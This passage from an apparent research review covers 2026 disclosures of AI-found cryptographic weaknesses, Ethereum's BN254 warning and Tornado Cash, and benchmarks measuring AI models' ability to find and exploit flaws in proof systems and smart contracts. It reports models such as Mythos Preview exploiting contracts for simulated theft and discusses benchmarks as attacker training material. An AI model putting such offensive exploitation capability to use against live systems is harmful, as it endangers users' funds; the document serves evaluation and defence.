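On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director made the reports public in a joint statement. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes the agencies as warning of discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies added that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat", and did not name the affected algorithms.

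The NSA published a separate notice the same day, and it was much more urgent.

| | Joint statement by three agencies | NSA's own notice |
|---|---|---|
| Main audience | Anyone who uses the affected cryptography | Owners, operators and vendors of the most sensitive government networks |
| Description of the danger | No immediate and widespread threat | Adversaries are already collecting data to decrypt later |
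| Advice | Upgrade faster | "Immediately accelerate" the move to quantum-resistant encryption |

The last two entries on the danger are compatible. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the NSA is concerned about adversaries who store encrypted data now and wait for AI breakthroughs that will let them read it. A military secret may still matter in ten years, and replacing the encryption on a large network takes years, so an attack that nobody can carry out yet can justify starting the replacement now.

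The NSA also told operators to find and remove several encryption methods that the government has not approved, including some that websites commonly use. A method may be on this list only because it never met the government's requirements, so the list doesn't show what the AI companies found.

Some press coverage claimed more than the agencies did. The headline of Tangermann (2026), *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, attributes to the NSA a claim that does not appear in the passages the article quotes. A discovery can reduce a system's security without making an attack practical. The article itself notes that no AI company had publicly announced an algorithm that could break current public-key encryption.

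### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed

Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI gave their own account in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They say that in recent months, while testing models they had not released, their researchers separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies do not say whether they found the same weaknesses or how much of the work the models did.

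They locate the weaknesses in "the underlying mathematics" and say these weaknesses have always existed. The weaknesses therefore differ from the bugs in Orchard or OpenVM, which engineers introduced by leaving out a check and could fix by adding it.

| Question | What the companies say |
|---|---|
| What is affected? | Some cryptography that protects the internet, not named |
| What is unaffected? | The post-quantum standards of the US standards institute NIST |
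| Is there an immediate threat to the public? | No |
| What are they withholding? | Their methods and the exact dates of discovery |
| What should others do? | Move to post-quantum cryptography faster |

The companies also say the weaknesses are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattice cryptography. Their assurance about NIST's standards doesn't cover HAWK, because it was only a candidate.

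Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are also adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They will move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, starting with the most critical ones before then.

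The new migration date is some evidence that the companies take the weaknesses seriously, since moving their systems years early is expensive. But the public cannot tell how much less computation any attack now needs. "Weakness" could describe a method that reduces a system's security from 128 bits to 120, which would be a notable mathematical result but leave users safe, or one that reduces it to 60, which would be an emergency.

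The companies also do not mention proof systems. If one of the weaknesses does affect these systems, the danger would differ from the one that worries the NSA. Stored messages remain exposed after their owners change the encryption, because an attacker already has copies. A forged proof, by contrast, works only while some verifier accepts it, so a blockchain that replaced its proof system in time would prevent new forgeries. The replacement would not protect encrypted payment details already on the chain or help contracts that nobody can change.

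Blockchain developers had to decide what to do without knowing which systems were affected. Nine Bitcoin developers said on 3 December that they knew of no concrete attack and had no nonpublic information (Halvorsen, 2026, *Buterin*). They still plan to draft proposals for post-quantum signatures by the end of January 2027.

### The warning about BN254

The Ethereum Foundation's warning came on 6 December, the day after the companies' statement. Foundation researchers Justin Drake and Antonio Sanso, who had found the missing BN254 check in Besu in 2025, wrote it. CoinLab's *EF warns BN254 is insecure, urges Tornado Cash users to exit* (2026) quotes their main conclusion: "BN254 should now be treated as insecure, including against classical, non-quantum attackers."

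BN254 is common in blockchain proofs largely because Ethereum has built-in functions for it, which make a proof cheap to verify. Some zkVMs produce proofs that rely only on hash functions, then compress them into a final SNARK on BN254 to save money on Ethereum. The application then depends on BN254's security, however strong the original proof is.

Drake and Sanso name Tornado Cash, RAILGUN and Privacy Pools as privacy applications that use the curve. They also ask the developers of rollups and bridges (services that move assets between blockchains) to review their other safeguards. They say Ethereum's base layer and coins in ordinary wallets need no action because transaction signatures use a different curve.

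### From 128 bits to about 100, and perhaps less

Cryptographers already knew that BN254 was weaker than its size suggests. The weakness comes from its pairing, which turns a problem about points on the curve into one about elements of a much larger field, each about 3,050 bits long. Mathematicians have developed faster methods for such fields than the square-root method, which would be impractical at this size. No equivalent methods are known for ordinary curves.

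An attacker can choose whichever route takes less computation. Zellic's *BN254 security level*, part of an earlier audit, says that one of these methods, the special tower number field sieve, reduced the estimated security of BN254 to around 102 bits. Zellic did not consider proofs on the curve directly at risk at the time, but warned that further research could lower the figure. It adds that Zcash had switched to another curve, BLS12-381, for this reason. The 102-bit estimate was already well below the Foundation's 128-bit target for proofs that would secure Ethereum.

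A much lower figure appeared with the December warning, when Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin put BN254 at about 78 bits (Torpey, 2026, *Ethereum Founder Says Part of the Network's Cryptography Is 'No Longer Comfortably Safe'*). Each lost bit halves the work, so the gap between these estimates is very large. The last column below is calculated for a million machines that each perform a trillion steps per second.

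| Estimate for BN254 | Steps in an attack | Time on the imagined machines |
|---|---|---|
| 127 bits, from the square-root method | 2 × 10³⁸ | 5 trillion years |
| About 102 bits, from Zellic | 5 × 10³⁰ | 160,000 years |
| About 78 bits, from Buterin | 3 × 10²³ | 3.5 days |

These times are only illustrative. A step in one method may take much longer than a step in another, and the calculation leaves out memory requirements, which can make an attack impractical even when the number of steps looks manageable.

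### Researchers who question the evidence

Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the wallet maker Ledger, made this objection to the figure of 78 bits. He thinks the figure comes from CurveSmash, a public website that challenges people to attack elliptic curves. CurveSmash had not accepted any of the submitted attacks, and its scores leave out the enormous amount of memory such an attack would need. Guillemet also complained that the Foundation's warning "names no attack, no cost, no security level", though he considers it legitimate to warn users.

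Neha Narula, who directs MIT's Digital Currency Initiative, guessed that the Foundation had received no private information about BN254 and that somebody there had noticed the CurveSmash results. If she is right, the warning rests on public evidence, and Guillemet's objections to that evidence matter more.

Ariel Gabizon, who found Zcash's first counterfeiting flaw and later helped create the proof system PLONK, did not see why BN254's known weakness should combine with a new attack on elliptic curves. The known weakness comes from an attack through the large field, which need not make a direct attack on the curve any easier. For example, if a new method reduced the direct attack from 127 bits to 110, the attack through the field would still be easier, at 102 bits, so BN254 would be no weaker than before. The new method would matter for BN254 only if it brought the direct attack below 102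 bits or also improved the attack through the field.

Drake's position is much stronger than anything these researchers accept. In a separate post, he advised people to assume that BN254 "is cooked", meaning that well-resourced adversaries could carry out practical attacks. Torpey reports that Drake, one of the warning's authors, also connected it to the AI companies' recent findings, but that nothing public clearly shows a connection. The companies have not named BN254. The warning therefore cannot count as a known AI discovery.

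### Why Tornado Cash cannot be patched

Each withdrawal from Tornado Cash includes a proof that the user made one of the deposits, without revealing which one. Anyone who could forge this proof could withdraw money they had never deposited. Drake warned that a single forged proof could drain the service.

The Foundation could only advise users to leave, because Tornado Cash's contracts are immutable. Nobody can replace the verifier or make it reject proofs on BN254. The older Aztec contract had the same problem in June. Some of the other applications can change their contracts by a user vote.

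Tornado Cash's four pools held 306,483 ETH (Ethereum's currency), or about $444 million, according to CoinLab, which cited figures from the news site The Block. RAILGUN held about $100 million. In the first three hours after the warning, users withdrew about 5,150 ETH ($7.4 million) from Tornado Cash. This was less than 2% of the total, but at that pace the pools would be empty in a little over a week.

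Drake and Sanso advised users to withdraw calmly over the coming weeks and to send each deposit to a fresh address. This advice is hard to reconcile with Drake's claim that practical attacks are already within reach. If he is right, users who wait are taking a serious risk, since a thief could empty the pools first. But rushing is also dangerous, because users may make mistakes that reveal which deposits were theirs, and criminals can set up fake withdrawal sites.

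The second danger has a precedent in a suspected phishing case from August, described in 채 (2026), *이더리움재단 “BN254 안전하지 않다”…L1은 무사한데 토네이도 캐시 이용자엔 인출 권고*, an article on the Korean news site Wikitree. A Tornado Cash user claimed to have lost 1,010 ETH after following an old bookmark to a malicious site. Blockchain records show 810 ETH, then worth $1.86 million, arriving at a related address. Drake and Sanso therefore told users never to share a deposit note, the secret that controls a deposit, with anyone who offers to recover their money.

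The warning did not mention any theft that exploited a weakness in BN254. A forged withdrawal could look like an ordinary one, but the pools' balances are public, so honest users would notice a large theft once a pool had too little left to pay them.

### BLS12-381 and Zcash's Sapling pool

On the same day as the BN254 warning, Buterin wrote that BLS12-381, the larger curve that Zcash had adopted, was "no longer comfortably safe" and might be within the reach of a nation-state. This curve would be the obvious replacement for BN254. Ethereum uses it for the signatures of validators (the operators who approve new blocks) and for commitments to the data that rollups publish.

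His evidence was weaker than his conclusion might suggest. He relied on rumours from informal networks that he said had been right before, and he acknowledged that nobody with direct knowledge would yet say anything useful in public. Ian Miers, a cryptographer who helped to invent Zcash, said that the post matched what he was hearing third-hand. Several people may have been repeating the same rumour, so their agreement adds little evidence.

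Ethereum changed its plans before the government's notices. Buterin said its developers had spent the past five weeks reworking the roadmap to adopt hash-based cryptography as soon as practical, which means they began around the start of November. The Foundation has since said it will speed up this work even if this sets back other projects. Hash-based proof systems do not rely on the discrete logarithm problem being hard, but they still need a secure hash function and correct code.

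Ordinary wallets sign transactions with secp256k1, which is an elliptic curve like BN254. 채 relays the Foundation's view that secp256k1 remains safe. That view is compatible with a weakness specific to BN254, but it is harder to defend if Buterin's rumours about a weakness in elliptic curves in general are correct.

Zcash faced a similar decision about Sapling, the older shielded pool that had kept working while Orchard was closed. In November 2026, Zcash advised users to leave Sapling. Its proofs use BLS12-381 and depend on a trusted setup, so someone who could solve discrete logarithms on that curve could forge proofs. The advice came before Buterin's post, and the timing alone does not show that the same concern prompted both.

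Moving from Sapling to Ironwood removes the dependence on BLS12-381 and on the trusted setup, but Ironwood still relies on elliptic curves, namely Pallas and Vesta. These have no efficient pairing, so the route through a larger field that weakened BN254 cannot be used against them. But a fast method for discrete logarithms on all elliptic curves would allow counterfeiting in Ironwood too, since the Lean proof of its balance integrity assumes that no such method exists.

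## How well AI auditors perform and how to test them

The table compares seven of the best-documented cases in which AI models found cryptographic flaws. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Case | Layer of failure | Model | What people did | Confirmation | Cost | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zcash's Orchard pool | Circuit | Claude Opus 4.8 | Chose the circuit, built the harness, gave hints | Exploit on a private test network | $200, unconfirmed | – |
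| OpenVM | Pairing library | Not named (zkao) | Picked one finding out of many and checked it | Small proof of concept | – | Other findings not examined in depth |
| Starknet | Verifier code | Not named | Chose the target, supplied a database of past bugs | Forged proof accepted by unmodified verifiers | – | – |
| CIRCL | Library code | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3, zkao | Wrote instructions, checked each reported bug | Staff checks and Cloudflare's fixes | – | "Many" candidates, no count |
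| bron-crypto | Library code | Opus 4.6, Codex 5.3 | Validated 4 of 30 findings | Staff checks | – | Other 26 fixed before staff could check them |
| SNARG paper | Written security proof | Internal Gemini model | Wrote the prompt, judged the gap | Two outside experts and the paper's authors | – | "Noise", no count |
| HAWK | Underlying mathematics | Claude Mythos Preview | One researcher worked with the model | Designers withdrew the scheme | About $100,000 | – |

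People chose the target in every case, even at Starknet, where Axiom's staff picked the project before Sun's auditor ran on its own from a general prompt. Nobody treated a model's report as sufficient evidence, but the confirmations differ in strength. When an unmodified verifier accepts a proof of a false statement, there is little doubt that the flaw is real. The evidence for the gap in the SNARG paper is weaker because it depends on the judgement of a few specialists.

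Six of the seven accounts come from organisations that sell or develop the AI involved; the exception is the Orchard account by Wilcox and colleagues. The flaws are not in serious doubt, but these organisations chose which searches to report. The columns for cost and false positives are also the emptiest, and a project would need both figures to decide whether to pay for an AI audit.

### Why success stories do not give a detection rate

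A detection rate is the share of the bugs in some code that an auditor finds. Calculating it requires knowing the total number of bugs, which nobody knows for working software.

Published cases can't be used to estimate how often AI auditors succeed, because people rarely write about searches that fail. Suppose 50 teams each scan a different project, and each has a 5% chance of finding a serious bug. Two or three will probably succeed and announce it. A reader who sees only the announcements might think the method nearly always works.

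zkSecurity gives a glimpse of the searches behind the announcements. Of the more than 200 projects the firm scanned, its series of articles covers three. Outsiders can't tell how many of the others had no bugs, how many had bugs that the models missed, and how many have real bugs among the unchecked candidates.

People usually learn that an audit missed a bug only when someone else finds it. For example, Least Authority's *AI-Assisted Security Auditing in the Zcash Ecosystem* would read as a success if Hornby had not found the Orchard flaw the day the audit ended.

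Testing a model on documented bugs avoids the problem of not knowing how many bugs there are in total, but the model may have read about those bugs during training. A high score may then reflect memory, which doesn't help the model find undocumented bugs.

*BenchChecker* (2026) presents a way to detect whether a model has already seen the projects used in a bug-fixing benchmark. It needs only the model's text, whereas earlier methods need the probabilities that the model assigns to each word, which companies often keep private. BenchChecker uses snippets of code that are common in one project, rare elsewhere, and hard to guess from their surroundings. A model that can reproduce such a snippet has probably seen the project, but this doesn't establish how much the model's memory helped it with a particular bug.

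Even a reliable detection rate doesn't measure the work of rejecting false findings. Suppose that one run of an AI auditor finds a given bug 5% of the time. Then the chance that at least one of 20 independent runs finds it is about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). If those runs also produce 200 candidate findings, of which 4 are real, someone must reject the other 196. At two hours each, that takes 392 hours, or nearly ten weeks of full-time work for one expert.

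The auditor could raise the chance to 95% with 59 runs. At the same rate, those runs would produce 590 candidates, though many would be duplicates.

Averages can also mislead. Suppose the model has a 10% chance per run of finding each of half the bugs, and can never find the other half. Its average is 5% per run, but 20 runs would find only about 44% of the bugs, instead of the 64% expected if every bug had a 5% chance. No number of runs could find more than half. Readers could see this only if the evaluator published results for each bug as well as the average.

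### Known bugs in Circom circuits

The closest thing to a detection rate for proof systems comes from zkSecurity's *Circom-Auditor*, a free set of instructions that a general coding agent can load before it looks for flaws in Circom circuits. Seventeen helper agents read the same code. Twelve work from known attacks or focus on one class of bug, two work without the lists of known attacks, and three look for problems that fall between the categories.

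The agents then have to justify each finding. They discard it or demote it to a lead unless a dishonest prover could exploit the bug and cause harm. A fresh agent challenges whatever is left.

zkSecurity tested the tool on zkbugs, its public collection of flaws in circuits. The firm deleted the projects' version histories and switched off web access so that the agents could not look up the repairs. In one version of the test, the agents received only the faulty circuit and the components it needed. In the other, they had to search the whole codebase.

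| Tool | Isolated circuits (70 bugs) | Whole codebases (56 bugs) |
|---|---|---|
| Circom-Auditor with Claude Opus 4.8 | 66 (94%) | 40 (71%) |
| Circom-Auditor with GPT-5.5 | 64 (91%) | 14 (25%) |
| Ecne, a formal checking tool | 30 (43%) | 8 (14%) |
| Circomspect, a static analyser | Fewer than 30 | 13 (23%) |
| Picus, a solver-based tool (open-source version) | Fewer than 30 | 0 |

The older tools often failed because they could not compile the code or exceeded the limit of five minutes per bug. A longer limit did not help, according to zkSecurity. When Ecne did flag something, the user still had to work out whether an attacker could exploit it.

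GPT-5.5 did almost as well as Opus 4.8 on isolated circuits but far worse on whole codebases. zkSecurity suspects that Codex, the program that ran GPT-5.5, had a smaller context window and had to skip or summarise much of the code. The Codex runs also had a median length of only 8 minutes, compared with 19 for Claude, so the agents may have stopped too early. A test with equal running times could separate the two explanations.

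The difference between the columns is relevant to the Orchard case because an expert who chooses the right circuit gives the model roughly what it had in the first column. When Claude had to search a whole codebase, its share of missed bugs rose from 6% to 29%. The comparison is rough because the columns don't cover exactly the same bugs, but it is consistent with QuillAudits' unsourced claim that Opus 4.8 missed the Orchard flaw in three out of four broader runs.

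zkSecurity calls the totals an upper bound, because the models may have learned about these public bugs in training. It considers the gaps between tools more reliable. That is doubtful for the gap between AI and the older tools, because a solver cannot remember a bug it has read about. Training on the answers would raise only the AI's score.

The instructions are another possible leak because zkSecurity's experts based them on mistakes they repeatedly found in audits, and some of those mistakes may also be in zkbugs.

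zkSecurity ran each test only once per bug, so another attempt might have found a different set. A false alarm also cost the tool nothing. A bug counted as found if the final report described it, and zkSecurity published no count of the other findings. An auditor could get the same score with one accurate report or with fifty reports of which one was right.

The test covers only Circom, so it could not have included the bugs in Orchard or Starknet. Practitioners also already feel fairly well equipped at the circuit layer. For a study published in July 2026, Chaliasos and colleagues asked developers and auditors of zero-knowledge systems which flaws were hard to find by hand and which ones existing tools, including language models, covered adequately.

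| Type of flaw | Hard to find by hand | Adequately covered by tools |
|---|---|---|
| Under-constrained circuits | 72% | 70% |
| Mismatch between circuit and intended meaning | 53% | 30% |
| Proof system | 60% | 15% |
| Fiat–Shamir | 44% | 25% |
| Integration with the application | 26% | 5% |

These survey responses are opinions rather than measurements, but they suggest that a good score on circuits doesn't reliably predict performance on the layers where tools are weakest. Only 5% of respondents considered the software around the proofs well covered, and the thefts from Aztec Connect and Liquid both exploited that layer.

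### Cryptography problems and smart contracts

*AICrypto* tests general cryptographic ability in three parts worth 100 points each: 135 multiple-choice questions, 150 challenges in which a model must break faulty code and recover a secret message, and 30 proof problems from university courses. Models get three attempts at each challenge, with up to 100 actions per attempt.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of the 17 models, with 234.8 points out of 300, compared with 267.0 for the human experts. OpenAI's o3 missed three of the multiple-choice questions. The models came close to the experts on the proofs but did much worse on the challenges, which most resemble real attacks.

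All 17 models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably score much higher. But even a perfect score would not show that a model could audit a proof system. The proofs concern one-way functions, pseudorandomness and encryption rather than proof systems. Every challenge also contains a weakness, whereas an auditor doesn't know in advance whether there is one.

EVMbench, released in February 2026, tests work that is closer to auditing. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes three tasks based on flaws from 40 audits of smart contracts, the programs that hold and move money on Ethereum and similar blockchains. In the detection task, a model audits a project, and a second model checks which of the human auditors' findings appear in its report. In the repair task, the model must remove a flaw without breaking the program. In the exploitation task, it must steal money from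 a contract on a private blockchain, and a program checks the balances.

Xiao, Killian and colleagues built SCONE-bench from 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. A model has to both find the flaw and exploit it to steal as much as it can in a simulation, and its score is the value of what it steals. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together produced exploits worth $4.6 million on contracts attacked after their training data ended.

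| Test | Best published result |
|---|---|
| EVMbench, detection | 45.6% at launch (Claude Opus 4.6), later 67% (AuditAgent) |
| EVMbench, repair | 41.5% (GPT-5.3-Codex) |
| EVMbench, exploitation | 71.0% (GPT-5.3-Codex) |
| SCONE-bench, 12 contracts attacked in 2026 | All 12 exploited, for $35 million (Claude Mythos Preview) |

The launch scores for detection and repair come from The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*. The 67% is a vendor's own result, from Nethermind's *AuditAgent on EVMBench*. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reported the SCONE-bench result for Anthropic in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*. They gave each model eight attempts per contract. The next-best model stole about $20 million.

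A score in dollars depends heavily on how much money each contract happened to hold. A model that broke eleven contracts with little money in them could score lower than a model that broke a single contract with a lot.

EVMbench's answer key also contains errors. OpenZeppelin (2026), a security firm, found that at least four of the 120 flaws were labelled high-severity but nobody could exploit them in practice. An auditor that was always right would therefore score at most 97%, and one that repeated the human auditors' mistakes could score higher. OpenAI also acknowledges that it has no reliable way to judge findings outside the answer key, which could be false alarms or real bugs that people missed.

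In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) ran 26 combinations of model, harness and settings on the same detection task. The best result, 47.5%, was close to the original best, but the ranking changed considerably. An open-source harness beat the model companies' own harnesses in five of six comparisons, by 1.7 to 5 percentage points. One model did better at exploitation with reasoning effort set to low than with it set to the highest level.

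Roughly 36 of EVMbench's 40 projects date from before August 2025, so Peng and colleagues also collected 22 contracts that attackers had exploited after the release of every model they tested. The best agent detected 65% of these flaws, but none of the five combinations they tried carried out a profitable attack on any of the contracts. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had come second on EVMbench's detection task with one set of tools, came last on the new contracts. Each contract counts for almost five percentage points, so some of this change may be chance.

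Peng and colleagues concluded that finding a flaw was not the main obstacle to an attack. Two months later, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 recent contracts in SCONE-bench. The two tests used different contracts and rules, so comparing them doesn't measure progress exactly. But any general claim that AI can find such flaws but not exploit them is out of date.

EVMbench and SCONE-bench both leave out proof systems. They test contracts whose workings anyone can observe, and a successful attack changes a public balance, but a forged payment inside a shielded pool doesn't change one until someone withdraws the money. Finding a missing constraint also requires reasoning about witnesses that the normal software never produces. Thefts that exploited how a contract handled a proof, like the one from Aztec Connect, would fit these benchmarks better.

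Both tests also start from contracts with known flaws, so neither measures how an auditor behaves on sound code. SCONE-bench has a further bias because it includes only flaws that human attackers had already exploited.

### Company tests and thresholds

AI companies use capability evaluations partly to decide who gets access to a model. Cheng and colleagues write that Mythos Preview's skill at developing exploits was one of Anthropic's main reasons for giving it to selected defenders first instead of releasing it generally. No public test of this skill was difficult enough at the time, so Anthropic had judged the model by asking it to find and exploit unknown flaws.

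ExploitBench, one of two harder tests that appeared soon afterwards, uses 41 repaired bugs in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It divides an attack into 16 abilities, from triggering the bug to running any code the attacker chooses. Mythos Preview achieved the last of these for 21 of the bugs, and no other model using the same harness achieved it for any.

ExploitGym covers 898 repaired flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other software. Within two hours per task, Mythos Preview succeeded in 157 tasks using the intended flaw and in another 69 using a different flaw. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 15 tasks using the intended flaw within the same time limit.

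In both tests, the highest form of success is running unauthorised code. A forged proof makes the verifier accept a false statement while running only the code its developers wrote. A model that could forge proofs in every shielded pool but could not attack a browser would therefore fail both tests. On SCONE-bench, it would succeed only if the forged proof released money from one of the contracts.

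Whether a soundness break would count towards a cyber threshold (a level of ability at which a company adds safeguards) depends on how the company defines harm, as the Orchard exploit illustrates.

| Possible definition of a dangerous ability | Would the Orchard exploit count? |
|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code on a well-defended system | No, because Zcash nodes would run their normal code |
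| Finding and exploiting unknown flaws without expert help | Not on the evidence so far, because an expert chose the target and gave hints |
| Causing very large financial losses | Yes, if the attacker could sell the counterfeit coins |

A threshold based only on the first definition would miss the most serious failures of proof systems. The second requires comparing experts and novices on a soundness bug, which no public test has done. None of these software tests covers a mathematical weakness like the one in HAWK, although such a weakness in a widely used scheme could do more damage than any single bug.

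Companies could fix part of this by adding tasks that ask models to forge proofs to their cyber evaluations. The result would be easy to check by running the unmodified verifier on a private copy of the system and seeing whether it accepts a false statement.

### What a useful evaluation needs

The bugs used to test a model should be newer than its training data. An evaluator working with the code's developers could test models on the old version after a bug is fixed but before it is publicly disclosed. For the OpenVM flaw, disclosure came almost four weeks after GitHub reserved its identifier. Even before disclosure, though, the fix may be visible in a public repository.

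Evaluators could also create bugs by removing a constraint from a sound circuit. They would know the right answer and could produce as many examples as they liked. But a model that remembered the original circuit might notice the missing constraint without understanding what it did. Deliberate errors may also differ from those engineers make by accident. Evaluators should therefore report results for these bugs separately from results for natural ones.

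Live audit competitions are another source of unseen code. Many researchers examine a project for a prize, and independent judges decide which reports are valid. Zellic entered V12, its smart contract auditor, in six competitions. Judges rated two of V12's 25 findings high-severity, two medium, four low and nine informational. They rejected three because of formatting and ruled two out of scope.

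Competitions also show how hard each bug was for people to find. Of 323 researchers in one competition, 69 reported one of the high-severity flaws that V12 found. In a different competition, only 15 other participants reported the second high-severity flaw that V12 found. Bugs that only one or two people found would make a much harder test.

A good test also needs bug-free code to measure false alarms. Suppose two auditors each find eight of ten known flaws, but on ten bug-free circuits one reports one false alarm and the other reports 60. A test with only faulty circuits would give them the same score.

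Circuits with Lean proofs are good candidates for the sound examples if a program has checked the Lean model against the real constraints. But a proof covers only its specification. When zkSecurity's consultants formalised Orchard, one component had a flaw for empty messages, a case the final theorem excluded. An expert should therefore check any alarm on verified code before counting it as false.

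Comparisons are also unfair without fixed budgets. Chaliasos and Pham ran zkao on OpenVM for more than nine and a half hours, while a typical run of Circom-Auditor took less than 20 minutes. The number of attempts also matters. A model that succeeds in 5% of independent attempts has a 14% chance of at least one success in three attempts, as in AICrypto, and a 34% chance in eight, as in SCONE-bench. Evaluators should publish results for several budgets, in money and in hours of expert review.

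The users should include experts and novices. Peng and colleagues note that when EVMbench's designers gave an agent hints from people, its exploitation score rose from 65.2% to 95.7%. If an expert's hints help that much, a test without them may underestimate what an expert like Hornby could do with a model, and a test with them may overestimate what a novice could do. To measure offensive uplift, evaluators would also have to test both groups without the model.

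Evaluators should score finding, confirming and repairing a flaw separately. Chaliasos and Pham found that models could write convincing tests for bugs that did not exist. A working proof of concept should therefore count only if the verifier is unchanged and the statement it accepts is false. That standard would also let evaluators give credit for bugs that nobody expected. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (Sheng, Kezic and colleagues, 2026) does this for ordinary software by counting every distinct crash, not just one chosen in advance. For proof systems, the equivalent of a crash could be the verifier accepting a proof of a false statement.

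Repairs are harder to score. EVMbench passes a repair if the program's original tests still succeed and the known attack fails, but a repaired circuit could meet both conditions and still be unsound. In the division circuit from the first section, adding the constraint r < b blocks the false answer 2 remainder 7 but not 64 remainder 0. Where possible, a solver or a Lean proof should confirm that the repaired circuit accepts no false answers.

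Finally, evaluators have to repeat the tests with each new model because results go out of date within months. GPT-5 scored 33.3% on EVMbench's exploitation task, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% about six months later. Cheng and colleagues estimate that the money stolen by successive Claude models on SCONE-bench has recently doubled every 0.7 months, but that figure is imprecise because it is based on only twelve contracts.

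Testing new models also requires new bugs, which may be easier or harder to find than the old ones. Testing an older model on the new bugs as well would show whether a higher score reflects a better model or an easier test.

### Public tests as training material

OpenAI and Anthropic both released the tasks and software for their smart-contract tests so that outside researchers could use them. Cheng and colleagues argue that the field needs harder public benchmarks as models improve. But such a benchmark could also help train attackers. It contains flawed code, a goal and a program that checks whether an attack worked, and developers can use all three to train a model by trial and error. A verifier that accepts or rejects a proof would give a particularly clear training signal.

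Many of the flaws are already public, and defenders can train on them too. The benchmark's main contribution is turning scattered reports into exercises that run automatically. EVMbench's developers had to write some of the attack tests by hand, which suggests that this preparation is useful to anyone who wants to train a model.

A known flaw in a proof system may also still be exploitable, because an old verifier can stay in use for years, as Aztec's did. A public exercise based on such a verifier could let attackers practice a theft. Test designers should leave out any flaw that still affects a live system, including contracts that nobody can change.

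An independent organisation could keep the current bugs private, test each new model on them and publish the scores, along with the rules and the cost of each run. It could release old tasks once the affected systems were safe. But secrecy would make errors in the answer key harder to notice. OpenZeppelin could find the invalid flaws in EVMbench because OpenAI had published the data. So the organisation would need to let outside auditors inspect the private tasks under an agreement not to share them.

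## Whether defenders or attackers gain more

The model Hornby used to find the Orchard flaw was public, so a thief could have run the same search.

Defenders have some advantages over attackers. They can search code for flaws before it goes live, when it holds no money, and search again after every change. They can ask the engineers what a component should do. One repair protects every user, and a Lean proof can sometimes rule out other flaws of the same kind.

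Attackers need only one flaw, while defenders have to find them all. Most blockchain code is public, so attackers can run the same models on it as defenders. Attackers also have less sorting to do, because they can test every forged proof against a private copy of the real verifier and ignore whatever fails. Defenders can't ignore findings that lack a working exploit, because some of them are real bugs.

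Finding a bug protects nobody until someone fixes it, and fixes are falling behind. Trail of Bits lists 2,036 reports from an AI-assisted project that looks for bugs in 70 open-source codebases and helps fix them. Maintainers have merged fixes for 466 reports (23%), and another 213 fixes are waiting. The other 1,357 reports are labeled "reported + confirmed". Since the three numbers add up to 2,036, this last group is probably all the reports without a fix, not a count of confirmed bugs. Some may not need a fix, because the total includes reports that reviewers closed.

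### Faster searches and slow repairs

If AI speeds up both sides equally, the balance might seem to stay the same. A short calculation shows why it can shift.

Suppose a live system has one flaw. Defenders would take 40 months to find it on average and attackers 120 months, and for each side the chance of discovery is the same every month. Defenders then find it first three times out of four. If AI makes both sides ten times faster, the averages fall to 4 and 12 months, and defenders still find it first three times out of four. But attackers can also find the flaw while the defenders are preparing a repair. If the repair takes r months and attackers need t months on average, the chance that the repair comes in time is

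¾ × e^(−r/t).

| Speed of both searches | Four-day repair | Two-month repair | No repair possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 75% | 74% | 0% |
| 10 times faster | 74% | 63% | 0% |
| 40 times faster | 72% | 39% | 0% |

Zcash took about four days to repair Orchard. Cloudflare took 66 days to release a patch for the flaw Anthropic reported in CIRCL's BLS code. Faster searching by attackers makes little difference to a project that repairs its code as quickly as Zcash did, but a slower project can lose much of its advantage over them.

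A system with several flaws is in more danger because its developers have to win the race for each one. If it has five independent flaws, repairs take four days and searches are ten times faster, they would win all five races only about 22% of the time.

Defenders gain more from AI when their code is not yet live. In this example, a three-month review before launch would find the flaw only 7% of the time without AI, but 95% of the time if AI makes the search 40 times faster. AI makes attackers faster too, but they have nothing to steal until the launch. This head start is the best reason to expect that AI will eventually favour defenders, at least in new systems. Developers would have to repeat the search before each update, since updates apparently introduced the errors in both Liquid and stwo-cairo.

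The calculation assumes that every flaw is eventually found and that the two sides search independently. In practice, a model may never find some flaws, and people who run the same model tend to find the same flaws. When a much better model comes out, defenders and attackers could therefore discover an old flaw within days of each other.

### A repairable pool and an immutable contract

Orchard and Tornado Cash differ in most of the factors that decide whether an early discovery helps.

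| Factor | Orchard | Tornado Cash |
|---|---|---|
| Who searches first | A hired researcher, as far as anyone knows | A defender who finds a flaw first can only warn users |
| Time to repair | About four days | No repair is possible |
| Upgrades | Possible if miners and other operators install new software | Impossible |
| Visibility of theft | Hidden while the coins stay in the pool | A large theft becomes visible when the contract runs short |
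| Limit on the loss | The turnstile stops withdrawals at the pool's public balance | The contract cannot pay out more than it holds |

The ability to upgrade a system matters most, because it determines whether finding a flaw can lead to a repair. ZODL could repair Orchard before publishing the flaw, but nobody can repair an immutable contract. A public warning gives users a chance to withdraw their money, but it also helps thieves find the flaw. The only other defence is to take the money before a thief does, as white-hat hackers did at Foom, which requires a working exploit.

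An immutable contract still has some advantages over a shielded pool. Its public balance makes a large theft noticeable, and other projects can then check their own code for the same error. Counterfeiting inside a shielded pool gives no such warning. The turnstile's limit can also be high. Orchard held about $1.7 billion when Ironwood opened, nearly four times as much as Tornado Cash held in December.

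### No confirmed AI attack on a proof system

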